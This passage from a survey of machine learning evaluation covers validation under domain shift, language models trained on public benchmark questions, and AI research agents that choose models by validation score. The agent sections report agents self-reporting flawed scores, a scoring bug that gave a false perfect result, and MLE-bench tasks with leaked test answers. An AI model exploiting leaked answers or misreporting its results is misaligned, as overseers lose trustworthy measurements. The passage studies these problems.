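Most of the held-out rule's deficit comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, it trails the training-domain rule by only 0.8 points. Colored MNIST has three domains, and *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) explains that the link between colour and label reverses in one of them. With one domain reserved for testing and another held out for validation, the rule has to compare settings using models trained on a single domain, and those models can't learn that colour is unreliable.

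Koh and colleagues found a small advantage for validation data from a new source. On Camelyon17, tuning on the fourth hospital gave 70.3% on the test set, compared with 65.8% for tuning on the training hospitals, a difference of just under two standard errors. On five other WILDS datasets, the choice of validation set changed the test score by at most 1.2 points. Both studies suggest that the source of the validation data makes little difference on most tasks and a large difference on a few.

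The 34,904 patches from Camelyon17's fourth hospital give a precise estimate of accuracy at that hospital but little information about accuracy at a fifth, because they represent only one new source. This is an extreme case of Miller's problem of grouped questions, with a single group. The wildlife task in WILDS has 32 cameras in its shifted validation set and 48 others in its test set. The same four training methods ranked in the same order on both sets, except that ordinary training and CORAL, which were nearly tied on validation, changed places. The methods also differed more from one another on this task, which made them easier to rank. A developer with data from many hospitals should therefore hold out several of them, even if each supplies only a few slides.

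Choosing models by their test-domain scores gave the best results, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. It measures how well a method could do if developers already had labelled data from the new domain. Developers without such data need to know how well the model they would choose will perform. On Colored MNIST, IRM trailed ordinary training by 0.2 points when models were chosen by training-domain scores, but led it by 11.7 points when they were chosen by test-domain scores. IRM could produce a much better model, but validation data from the training domains did not identify it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes such failures to shortcuts that also work on the validation set, so models that use them score best there.

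Repeatedly choosing models by their test-domain score also reintroduces adaptive overfitting, which is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only 20 queries per method. A team with labelled data from the new source may gain more by training on some of it than by using it only to choose models. Adding a single slide from Camelyon17's test hospital to the training data raised accuracy at that hospital by 12 points.

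Without labels from the new source, a developer can try to estimate accuracy from the model's behaviour on unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail on datasets where subgroups differ by a strong shortcut.

Another option is to score known subgroups of the familiar data separately, as with the unusual backgrounds. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing a model by average validation accuracy can give much worse results than choosing by accuracy on the worst group. Scoring groups separately requires group labels and enough items in each group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups in all but one dataset had only two samples. Validation scores averaged over groups greatly overestimated test performance and were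 sometimes higher for the wrong settings. A model that is right on half of a minority group will get both samples right a quarter of the time, so about 25 of 100 such models would have a perfect score on that group.

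## Language models trained on public evaluation questions

Developers train language models on much of the public web, where many benchmark makers publish their questions and answers, so they can train a model on evaluation questions without meaning to. The SQuAD 2.0 submission that Card and colleagues suspected of training on the development set stood out because it scored 20 points lower on a hidden test set. Training on evaluation questions is usually much harder to detect in language models, because many of their benchmarks have no hidden test set and few developers publish their training data.

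### How evaluation questions reach a model

In the simplest case, a model is trained on the test questions and their answers, either deliberately or because someone copied them to a web page, a code repository or another dataset. Developers often try to prevent this by deleting training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this doesn't catch paraphrases. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a reworded version of the test set of GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The reworded version keeps the original numbers and answers, so a model trained on it has still seen the test answers.

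A developer can also train on many problems of the same type without using any test questions. ARC-AGI, for example, is a series of benchmarks whose puzzles are meant to be new to the solver. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI trained o3 on the public training puzzles of the first version. The model then scored 75.7% on puzzles the organisers had not published.

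Training on the answers makes a score false, because it overstates how well the model would do on new questions. Suppose a model can solve a share a of new questions and has memorised the answers to a random share m of the test questions. Memory only helps with questions the model would otherwise get wrong, so its score is

a + m × (1 − a).

A model that can solve 70% of new questions and has memorised 20% of the answers scores 76%. It would rank above a model that has memorised none of the answers and scores 73%, even though the second model is three points better on new questions.

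Training a model on the same type of task as the test makes comparisons with models that lacked this training unfair, but its score can still be accurate. o3's 75.7% was a reasonable estimate of how it would do on more puzzles of that kind. Comparing it with a model that had never been trained on such puzzles does not show which is better at unfamiliar problems in general, or which would be better after equal training.

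### Test questions without the answers

Some benchmark makers, such as Kaggle, publish the test questions but withhold the answers. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, tested whether training on such questions inflates scores on 25 text classification tasks. He trained one copy of BERT or GPT-2 on 50 to 500 unlabelled texts from the test set, and another on the same number of unlabelled texts from elsewhere in the same dataset. He then trained both copies to do the task using the same 50 or 100 labelled examples, and scored them on the same test.

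Extra training on the other texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the amount of data. Training on the test texts instead changed the average by only −0.4 to +0.5 points. Dubey also found no inflation when he trained GPT-2 long enough to overfit, or when he trained Mistral 7B, a larger model, on complete prompts that listed the possible classes.

These experiments used at most 500 texts per task, and Mistral may already have seen some of the datasets, which would hide an effect. Still, they suggest that most of the harm comes from training on the test answers. Evidence that a model has seen test data also doesn't establish that its score is inflated. On one task, a standard statistical test for contamination flagged the model trained on unlabelled test texts (p = 0.015), even though its accuracy was not inflated.

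### GSM1k, a private twin of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for inflated scores on GSM8K by writing a new test set to match it. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on annotators, who worked without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new problem with that number of steps. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. These checks and a quality audit cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then cut it to 1,205 so that the magnitudes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

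Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k is probably not much harder, though 14 people are too few to rule out a small difference. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K was released, each did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak because one of them, the largest GPT-2 model, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its score could hardly have been lower on GSM1k.

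The table shows some of the results. The standard prompt included five examples from GSM8K's training set, and the alternative prompt used examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. Drops are in percentage points and were rounded separately. A negative drop means the model did better on GSM1k.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
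| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | 0.1 |

Yi-6B-Chat has the largest drop in the latest version of the paper, at eight points. An earlier version gave 13, and some later papers still quote that figure. Sampling noise gives each drop a standard error of about one to two points, so the largest drops are clearly real, but the smallest could be zero.

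Scores also depend on the prompt. DeepSeekMath scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the alternative one, so its standard score was low mostly because it didn't answer in the expected format. With the alternative prompt, it had the second-largest drop of all the models.

Most pairs of strong models ranked in the same order on GSM8K and GSM1k. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 models that scored above 85% on GSM8K, four changed order on GSM1k and one became a tie. But reversals can be large. Math-Shepherd led Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.9 points on GSM8K and trailed it by 8.1 on GSM1k. With the alternative prompt, it led by 1.0 points on GSM8K and trailed by 6.2 on GSM1k.

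### Did the models memorise GSM8K?

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a model's score could drop on GSM1k because the model memorised GSM8K questions, because GSM1k is harder in some way that was not matched to GSM8K, or because the model adapted only to GSM8K's style. Extra difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the results, because models with similar GSM8K scores should then have similar drops. Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B scored within 1.4 points of each other on GSM8K, but Phi-2 lost 6.3 points on GSM1k and Llama 2 70B lost 0.8.

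Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation more directly by calculating the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Those that assigned higher probabilities to the questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as a squared correlation, which would make the relationship much stronger, but the p-value fits an unsquared correlation of 0.36. A rank correlation of that size accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks.

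Several models do not fit the pattern. Mixtral 8x22B assigned the GSM8K text the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their drops were nearly the same. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model used in its training passed on information about correct reasoning chains. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability but had almost no drop. Their public training data contain a few GSM8K examples, which evidently had little effect.

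Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on problems written to resemble GSM8K, or used GSM8K scores to choose among versions of a model. Choosing by score is adaptive overfitting rather than contamination.

The best models at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, showed little or no drop. This is weaker evidence of clean training data than it appears, because a model that can already solve nearly every problem gains little from memorising answers. By the formula above, Yi-6B-Chat would have had to memorise about 12% of the answers to account for its drop. If GPT-4o had memorised the same share, its score would have risen by only 0.9 points, less than one standard error. Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models may have seen GSM8K and still learned to solve such problems. Either way, these models' GSM8K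 scores were close to their true accuracy on problems of this kind.

### Newer models

GSM1k's results date from 2024, and its makers promised to publish the questions by June 2025, so the test may no longer be private. Later studies mostly use altered versions of GSM8K. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), mild changes to the numbers in the questions raised logical error rates by six percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and four for Mistral 7B, but by only about one for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o. Two other small models made fewer errors on the altered questions.

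*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measures contamination as the share of questions on which a model becomes less confident after seeing other questions from the same set. It assumes that seeing them should make the model more confident unless it has already memorised the set. For four small models, the score ranged from 21% to 78% on GSM8K and was zero on a version with redefined arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that only memorisation can explain this difference, but examples with redefined operators also teach the model the new rules, which could raise its confidence whether or not it had memorised the originals. The two studies' results also conflict for Gemma 2 2B, which had the largest increase in errors in the first and the lowest contamination score in the second.

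*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence on recent models. It tested four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, answered the question, and then kept writing. If it wrote a different test question with the correct answer, it had almost certainly seen that question in training, because the prompt did not contain it.

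Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued through a test set in order. On the programming problems of HumanEval, it even reproduced a typing error from one of the originals. Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question as wrong:

| Base model | GSM8K reproduced | HumanEval reproduced | Average score | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
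|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when reproduced questions earn no credit. However, this adjusted score is a poor estimate of its ability, because it could probably have solved many of those questions without having seen them. On GSM8K, the adjustment lowers its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. ERNIE did not reproduce 19.9% of the questions, and it answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the ones it did reproduce.

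The 86% may also be inflated, since ERNIE could have memorised questions that it never wrote out. The matching rule is also strict. ERNIE's detected share is only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which has the same programming problems as HumanEval but its own reference solutions. Qin and colleagues accept that a model may have trained on test questions even if they find none that it reproduces. Their results show that ERNIE trained on test questions, but new questions would be needed to measure how much this helped.

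They also found signs of leakage in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished assistant. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents tasks on a computer's command line and grades them with hidden tests. While working, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, whereas the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. In one case, when asked to list its instructions for harmonising a melody, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. That example is weak evidence by itself because music textbooks give similar ranges, but guesswork does not easily explain the difference between the two models.

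Results on altered coding tasks are more ambiguous. On 89 tasks with changed requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, but the altered tasks may simply be harder. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, a change that chance could easily produce with so few tasks.

### NitiBench+, with one public split and one hidden split

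A benchmark maker can check for contamination by publishing one part of the data and hiding another part that matches it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) does this with 1,670 Thai court cases. A model must give a verdict, explain it and cite the relevant law, and three AI judges grade the answer from 0 to 10 on the scale used for Thai bar examinations. The public validation split has 498 cases and the hidden test split has 500, covering the same 17 areas of law in nearly equal shares. No validation case shares a question with a test case. The other 672 cases are a reserve in case the test split leaks.

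They compared 13 models on both splits under three conditions:

| Condition | Average difference | Largest difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.967 |
| With the relevant law supplied | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.995 |
| With a search tool | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.989 |

The validation score predicted the test score very well, with differences measured in points on the ten-point scale. The order of the models was almost as stable. Apart from a few ties, only six of the 234 pairwise comparisons reversed, and in each the validation lead was below 0.1 points.

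These 13 models' scores ranged widely, from 0.9 to 4.9, on the test split with a search tool. The five best models on the public leaderboard, none of them among the 13, all score between 7.53 and 7.78. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen have consecutive scores only 0.01 points apart, so the high correlations provide little evidence about which of them is better.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also use the two splits to check for contamination. Because none of the 13 models' scores differed by more than 0.16 between the splits, they say that a new model that scores far higher on validation than on test was trained on the validation split. Suppose a model scores 7.5 on new cases and 10 on any case it has memorised. It would have to memorise 6.4% of the validation split, or about 32 cases, to produce a gap of 0.16. The check should therefore detect memorisation of the whole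 split, but not of a couple of dozen cases.

Comparing validation and test scores also fails to detect anything that raises both. The official answers are word-for-word extracts from court decisions, so a model trained on those decisions may have seen the answers to both splits. Training on other Thai cases would also raise both scores, though that improvement might reflect real ability. Training on the validation split may also teach a model some law that helps it on the test split, which narrows the gap between the two scores.

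### Public and hidden scores on ARC-AGI and SWE-bench Pro

ARC-AGI has public puzzles, a semi-private set that the organisers send to companies' models, and a private set that very few people can access. In the second version, the semi-private and private sets each have 120 puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report record scores only on these two sets, and the semi-private set has some risk of leakage because commercial models have processed it.

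The Decoder reports that many language models do significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, and says contamination is the likely cause. The drop alone doesn't prove contamination, because harder semi-private puzzles would also cause it. ARC Prize tracks how the gap changes over time, which partly avoids this problem because a fixed difference in difficulty should affect every year's models. It treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. A small gap can therefore mean either that both sets are clean or that both are contaminated.

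The organisers also release a new version roughly every year. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private set of the third version. New tasks reduce the risk of contamination, but scores this close to zero are of little use for ranking models.

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether AI agents can fix bugs and add features in real software. According to Scale Labs, the public set has 731 tasks from open-source projects, and a private set has 276 tasks from the code of 18 startups. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones.

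This gap is weak evidence of contamination, because Scale AI describes the private set as harder and startup code may differ from open-source code in many ways. The gap is also only about 1.8 standard errors, and fewer if tasks from the same codebase tend to succeed or fail together. Scale has held out a further 858 tasks to check whether models have overfitted the public set.

Even the public scores are hard to compare for newer models. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, found in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and several other recent models had no score from Scale's standardised public test. OpenAI recommended the benchmark after finding design flaws and contamination in an older one, SWE-bench Verified, but Hanks reports in *SWE-bench Pro* that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the public tasks.

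### Giving every model the same practice

If some models have been trained more than others on a task, one remedy is to train them all on it before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained every model on each benchmark's training set for five epochs, then tested the version that did best on a validation set.

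Success was measured by how closely the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite order fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Tau between GSM8K and the other mathematics benchmark rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

This is good evidence that unequal practice causes many of the disagreements between benchmarks. But the method doesn't correct a contaminated score. A model that has memorised test answers can still reproduce them after the extra training, and other models don't learn them from the training set. The method also measures how good a model can become with training, which a developer needs to know before adapting a model to a task, but not before using one as it is.

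The method requires a training set for every benchmark and the ability to train every model, so it can't be used on many commercial models. All the models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters and were released before 2025, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

### Fresh questions

New questions avoid memorised answers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* argues that competitions should supply these questions because they regularly produce new tasks, which many teams attempt at the same time. Nearly all of its authors work at Kaggle, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they are frank about how often competitions leak information about the test data. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found and exploited a research paper that described the test data. In another, on detecting signals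 from space, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the file timestamps revealed the answers.

They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. By that standard, GSM1k leaked when Zhang and colleagues first sent its questions to commercial models, and NitiBench+'s test split and ARC-AGI's semi-private set have leaked too. This seems too strict for everyday use, since a company that receives only the questions still has to solve them, and Dubey's results suggest that questions alone do little harm. But the standard is a sensible precaution if a company might store the questions and have someone write answers to train on.

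Questions written after a model's stated knowledge cutoff may still have been in its training data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) tested a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with physics problems from July 2025. The model's stated cutoff was January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026. Companies often develop several models from the same initial training, so further training could have included the problems without changing the stated cutoff. The paper therefore treats contamination as possible. Questions written after the model's release provide a safer test.

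Using new questions makes progress harder to track because a new set is rarely exactly as hard as the last one. To compare older models with newer ones, a developer has to run the older models on the new set, which is only possible while those models are still available.

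## AI research agents that choose by validation score

An AI research agent is a language model with tools for writing and running code, so it can build and tune machine learning models without a human developer. It may train dozens of candidates in a day, score each on validation data and submit the one that scores best. Agents therefore face the same problem as human developers, but it is easier to study in agents because researchers can keep every candidate and rerun the whole search under different rules.

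### MLE-bench and its selection gap

The usual test for these agents is MLE-bench, which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024. It consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent gets the task description and the training data, usually has 24 hours, and must predict the answers for a hidden test set. MLE-bench then places the result on the leaderboard of the people who originally entered. The medal rate is the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal. If a leaderboard has N entries and the agent ranks in place R, its percentile rank is

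(N − R) / (N − 1) × 100.

Agents on MLE-bench get no feedback from the test set, unlike human Kaggle entrants, who get a public score for every submission, so they have to score their candidates on held-out training data.

An agent may well produce a better candidate than the one it submits. Toledo and colleagues measured this in 2025 by choosing each run's final submission by test score instead of validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real agent could choose this way, and even a perfect validation method would not recover the whole difference, because the best test score is partly due to luck on the test items.

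MLE-bench also has some faulty tasks. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, repaired four of the 30 competitions they used. In three, the files given to the agent revealed the test answers, and in the fourth, the agent lacked the molecular structures it needed to make good predictions. The maintainers know about these faults but have left them in place to keep old leaderboard results valid. An agent that finds leaked answers can get a test score far above what its validation scores would predict.

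### AIRA2's fixed, hidden evaluation

Toledo and colleagues also found that agents' results got worse when the search ran longer. They attributed this to overfitting, since the agents used the same validation data to guide the search and to make the final choice. The paper on AIRA2, an agent from Meta, tests a different explanation. Toledo is one of AIRA2's lead developers, so this is partly a team revising its own earlier view.

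AIRA2 keeps a population of candidate solutions, which eight workers improve or combine in parallel, each on its own GPU. Before the search begins, the researchers divide the labelled data once, at random:

- The agents train their models on 80% of the data.
- A central program scores every candidate on a search set (10%), and these scores guide the search.
- The program uses a selection set (the other 10%) only to pick the final submission.

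The agents never see the labels in the search and selection sets. They learn only each candidate's search score.

In earlier systems, the agent chose its own validation split, wrote its own scoring code and reported the result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. A candidate may get an easy split, the scoring code may have a bug, or the system may read the wrong number from the output. In one contest, an agent had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It stored the correct labels as text but told the scoring function to expect numbers, so the function returned an error of zero for any predictions. The search treated this as a perfect score, which no later candidate could beat.

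To measure the effect of each part of the system, they removed one part at a time and ran each version three times on 30 MLE-bench competitions. The table gives average percentile ranks, which have standard errors of about four points:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents report their own validation scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
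| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Every candidate starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Single model calls instead of agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

After 72 hours, the version with self-reported scores was 19.7 points behind the full system, the largest loss in the table. That version made no progress after the first day, while the full system gained another four points. The paper's text gives smaller gaps than the table, with 18.4 points at 72 hours and 13.0 instead of 15.0 at 24 hours.

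They also compared choosing the final submission from the full system's candidates by search-set score and by selection-set score. When they chose by search-set score, test performance kept rising over time, whereas it should have fallen if the search had overfitted the search set. Choosing by selection-set score was hardly any better, and choosing by test score would have added only about four percentile points. They conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work was evaluation noise.

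### Was it noise or overfitting?

The comparison of search and selection scores is good evidence against overfitting. The two sets are the same size and come from the same source, but the agent used only one of them during its search. After three days of searching, that set was still about as good for making the final choice as the unused one. The result applies to this agent and this amount of searching, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that overfitting may become a problem when agents get more compute.

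The version with self-reported scores is harder to interpret because it differs from the full system in four ways. The agents write the scoring code, choose the split and can see the validation labels, and the search and the final choice no longer use separate data. The last difference probably mattered little, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the other three. An agent that can see the validation labels might overfit by training on them.

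The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on errors that build up during a long search. The version with self-reported scores was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, so most of the loss came early. Some of the loss may be due to training time rather than misleading scores, since an agent that uses five-fold cross-validation has to train each candidate five times and so can try fewer candidates.

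One problem covered by the term "evaluation noise" is that candidates scored on different splits lose the benefit of pairing, so chance has more influence on which one looks better. This makes the search less efficient, but it shouldn't make results worse over time, because the winner of a larger pool is better on average as long as the noise is roughly normal and equal for all candidates.

Scoring bugs can make results worse as a search continues. If, to take an invented figure, one candidate in 200 has a bug that gives it a perfect score, the chance that the search has found such a candidate is about 10% after 20 candidates and 63% after 200. Once found, the buggy candidate stays in first place however good later candidates are.

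The evidence supports the view that AIRA2's agents did not memorise their validation data, and that unreliable scoring caused much of the damage in earlier systems. Noise and overfitting overlap, though, because keeping the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for luck, which is a mild form of adaptive overfitting. For someone building an agent, the evidence suggests making the scoring more reliable before limiting how often the agent can use it.

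### Selection gaps of five search methods

A harness is the program around a language model that organises its work, for example by deciding which candidate to improve next. Brilliantov and colleagues compared several ways of organising a search, using the same language model (GLM 5.2) and 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench tasks. For each method, they compared the submission with the best validation score with the one that had the best test score. The table gives percentile ranks, with 95% intervals for the gap in parentheses:

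| Search method | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8–3.2) |
| Always improve the latest candidate | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4–2.9) |
| Always improve the best candidate | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0–5.1) |
| Balance promising and neglected candidates | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5–5.4) |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3–9.6) |

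One long session and a series of independent attempts produced equally good candidates, but the submissions chosen in the long session ranked five points higher, almost entirely because of better selection.

Another experiment used 14 tasks of intermediate difficulty and a 12-hour limit. Running three sessions in parallel instead of one raised the best available candidate by 7.2 percentile points but raised the chosen submission by only 0.9.

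Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because each independent attempt designs its own split, so the harness has to rank scores that are not on a common scale. A single session scores all its candidates on the same split. Their explanation fits Hambardzumyan and colleagues' account. However, parallel sessions also produce more candidates, which makes it more likely that one scores well by chance, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

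They also tried three remedies for the gap in independent attempts, this time with 12 hours per task:

| Remedy | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7–7.4) |
| Strict instructions on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9–7.3) |
| Shared starting solution and split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1–2.9) |
| Fixed split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4–5.9) |

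None of the remedies clearly improved the submission the agent would have made. The shared starting solution gave the smallest selection gap, but mainly because the best candidates were worse. A small gap is not a goal in itself, since an agent that produces only one candidate has no gap.

The last remedy is the closest to AIRA2's method, and it barely reduced the gap even though it made all the scores comparable. Two things may explain why AIRA2 still had a large gain. AIRA2's scores also steer the search, so one false score can mislead every later step, whereas in independent attempts it can only affect the final choice. Hiding labels also leaves less data for training. But the intervals are wide, and Brilliantov and colleagues say they can't draw strong conclusions. The gap of 4.5 points is close to the roughly four points that remained in AIRA2, so both may be near what ordinary sampling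 noise would produce.

### Validation and test gains on FML-bench

MLE-bench results usually compare whole systems, whereas *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied only the search strategy. In each of its 18 research tasks, which cover areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning, the agent has to improve an existing program. Six agents used the same language model (GPT-5.4), with three runs per task and 100 experiments per run. The agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark tested only the version with the best validation score.

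Zou and colleagues divide each improvement by the distance between the metric's worst and best possible values, so for accuracy, 0.01 is one percentage point. Their validation-test gap is the absolute difference between the validation improvement and the test improvement:

| Agent | Search strategy | Average test improvement | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search | 0.193 | 0.025 |
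| Autoresearch | Keep a change only if it helps | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | Tree search | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of ideas | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The average gap is 13% to 30% of the average test improvement, so the agents' gains on validation data mostly carried over to test data. But the gap is far larger than the difference of 0.001 between the two best agents. It counts cases where the test improvement was larger than the validation improvement as well as cases where it was smaller, so it doesn't measure overfitting. Since Zou and colleagues did not test the rejected versions, their results can't show whether any of them was better than the one the agent chose.

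Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the same kind of selection to the agents. One agent repeatedly rewrote another's code. The second agent searched using public scores, but a rewrite was kept only if it raised the average score on private data. Across 100 versions, this average rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

By then, the private data had served as a validation set for choosing among 100 agents, so Srikanth and colleagues tested some of the agents on four other benchmarks. The final version beat the original on all four, but an earlier version with a lower private score beat the final one on two, including MLE-bench.

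### Why a short description limits overfitting

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose a reason why repeated tuning by agents or people usually does so little harm. A successful strategy is typically a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a learning rate. A model that can be rebuilt from a short description can't depend on many details of the validation data.

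To make this precise, suppose someone writes down M possible descriptions before anyone sees the validation data, and each description determines one model. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its accuracy on n validation items being off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the M models is at most M times as large. Setting 2Me^(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

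ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list has a validation score within ε of its true accuracy. The guarantee covers all M models at once, so it holds regardless of how the agent chose among them or how many scores it saw before choosing.

If a strategy consists of ten choices with eight options each, M is 8^10, or about 1.07 billion. With 5,000 validation items and δ = 0.05, ln(2M/δ) is about 24.5. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.049, so the score is within 4.9 points of its true value. The same formula gives 1.9 points for a single model fixed in advance, so allowing for a billion possible strategies makes the bound only about two and a half times as wide.

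When M is large, this is nearly the formula for the best of k candidates, with k = M and the largest possible sampling noise. An agent that could only have ended up with one of M models can't overfit more than an agent that tried all M.

A long description loosens the bound enough to allow the gain from the boosting attack on a leaderboard. The attack's final submission depended on 400 yes-or-no facts about the public labels, so there were 2^400 possible results. On 4,000 items, the bound is then 19 points, well above the ten points that the attack gains.

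### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with agents based on Claude Opus. An agent can start afresh with no memory of earlier work, which a human researcher cannot do. They used eight datasets:

- census records
- synthetic gene-expression data
- film-review sentiment (SST-2)
- CIFAR-10
- ImageNet
- image generation
- language modelling
- human preferences between chatbot answers

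On each of eight datasets, an agent called the explorer tuned a model for up to several hundred rounds. It saw each model's validation score but not the validation items. The validation scores stayed close to the scores on held-out data on all eight datasets.

Each new best validation score counted as a checkpoint. For every checkpoint, a second agent read the explorer's records and summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent, the reproducer, then tried to build the model using only this summary and the training data. It matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, with two failures on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Summaries of 64 tokens did no better overall.

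For one language model, the results held up when the summary was shortened further to 16 tokens, but got much worse at eight tokens, which left no room for details such as the batch size.

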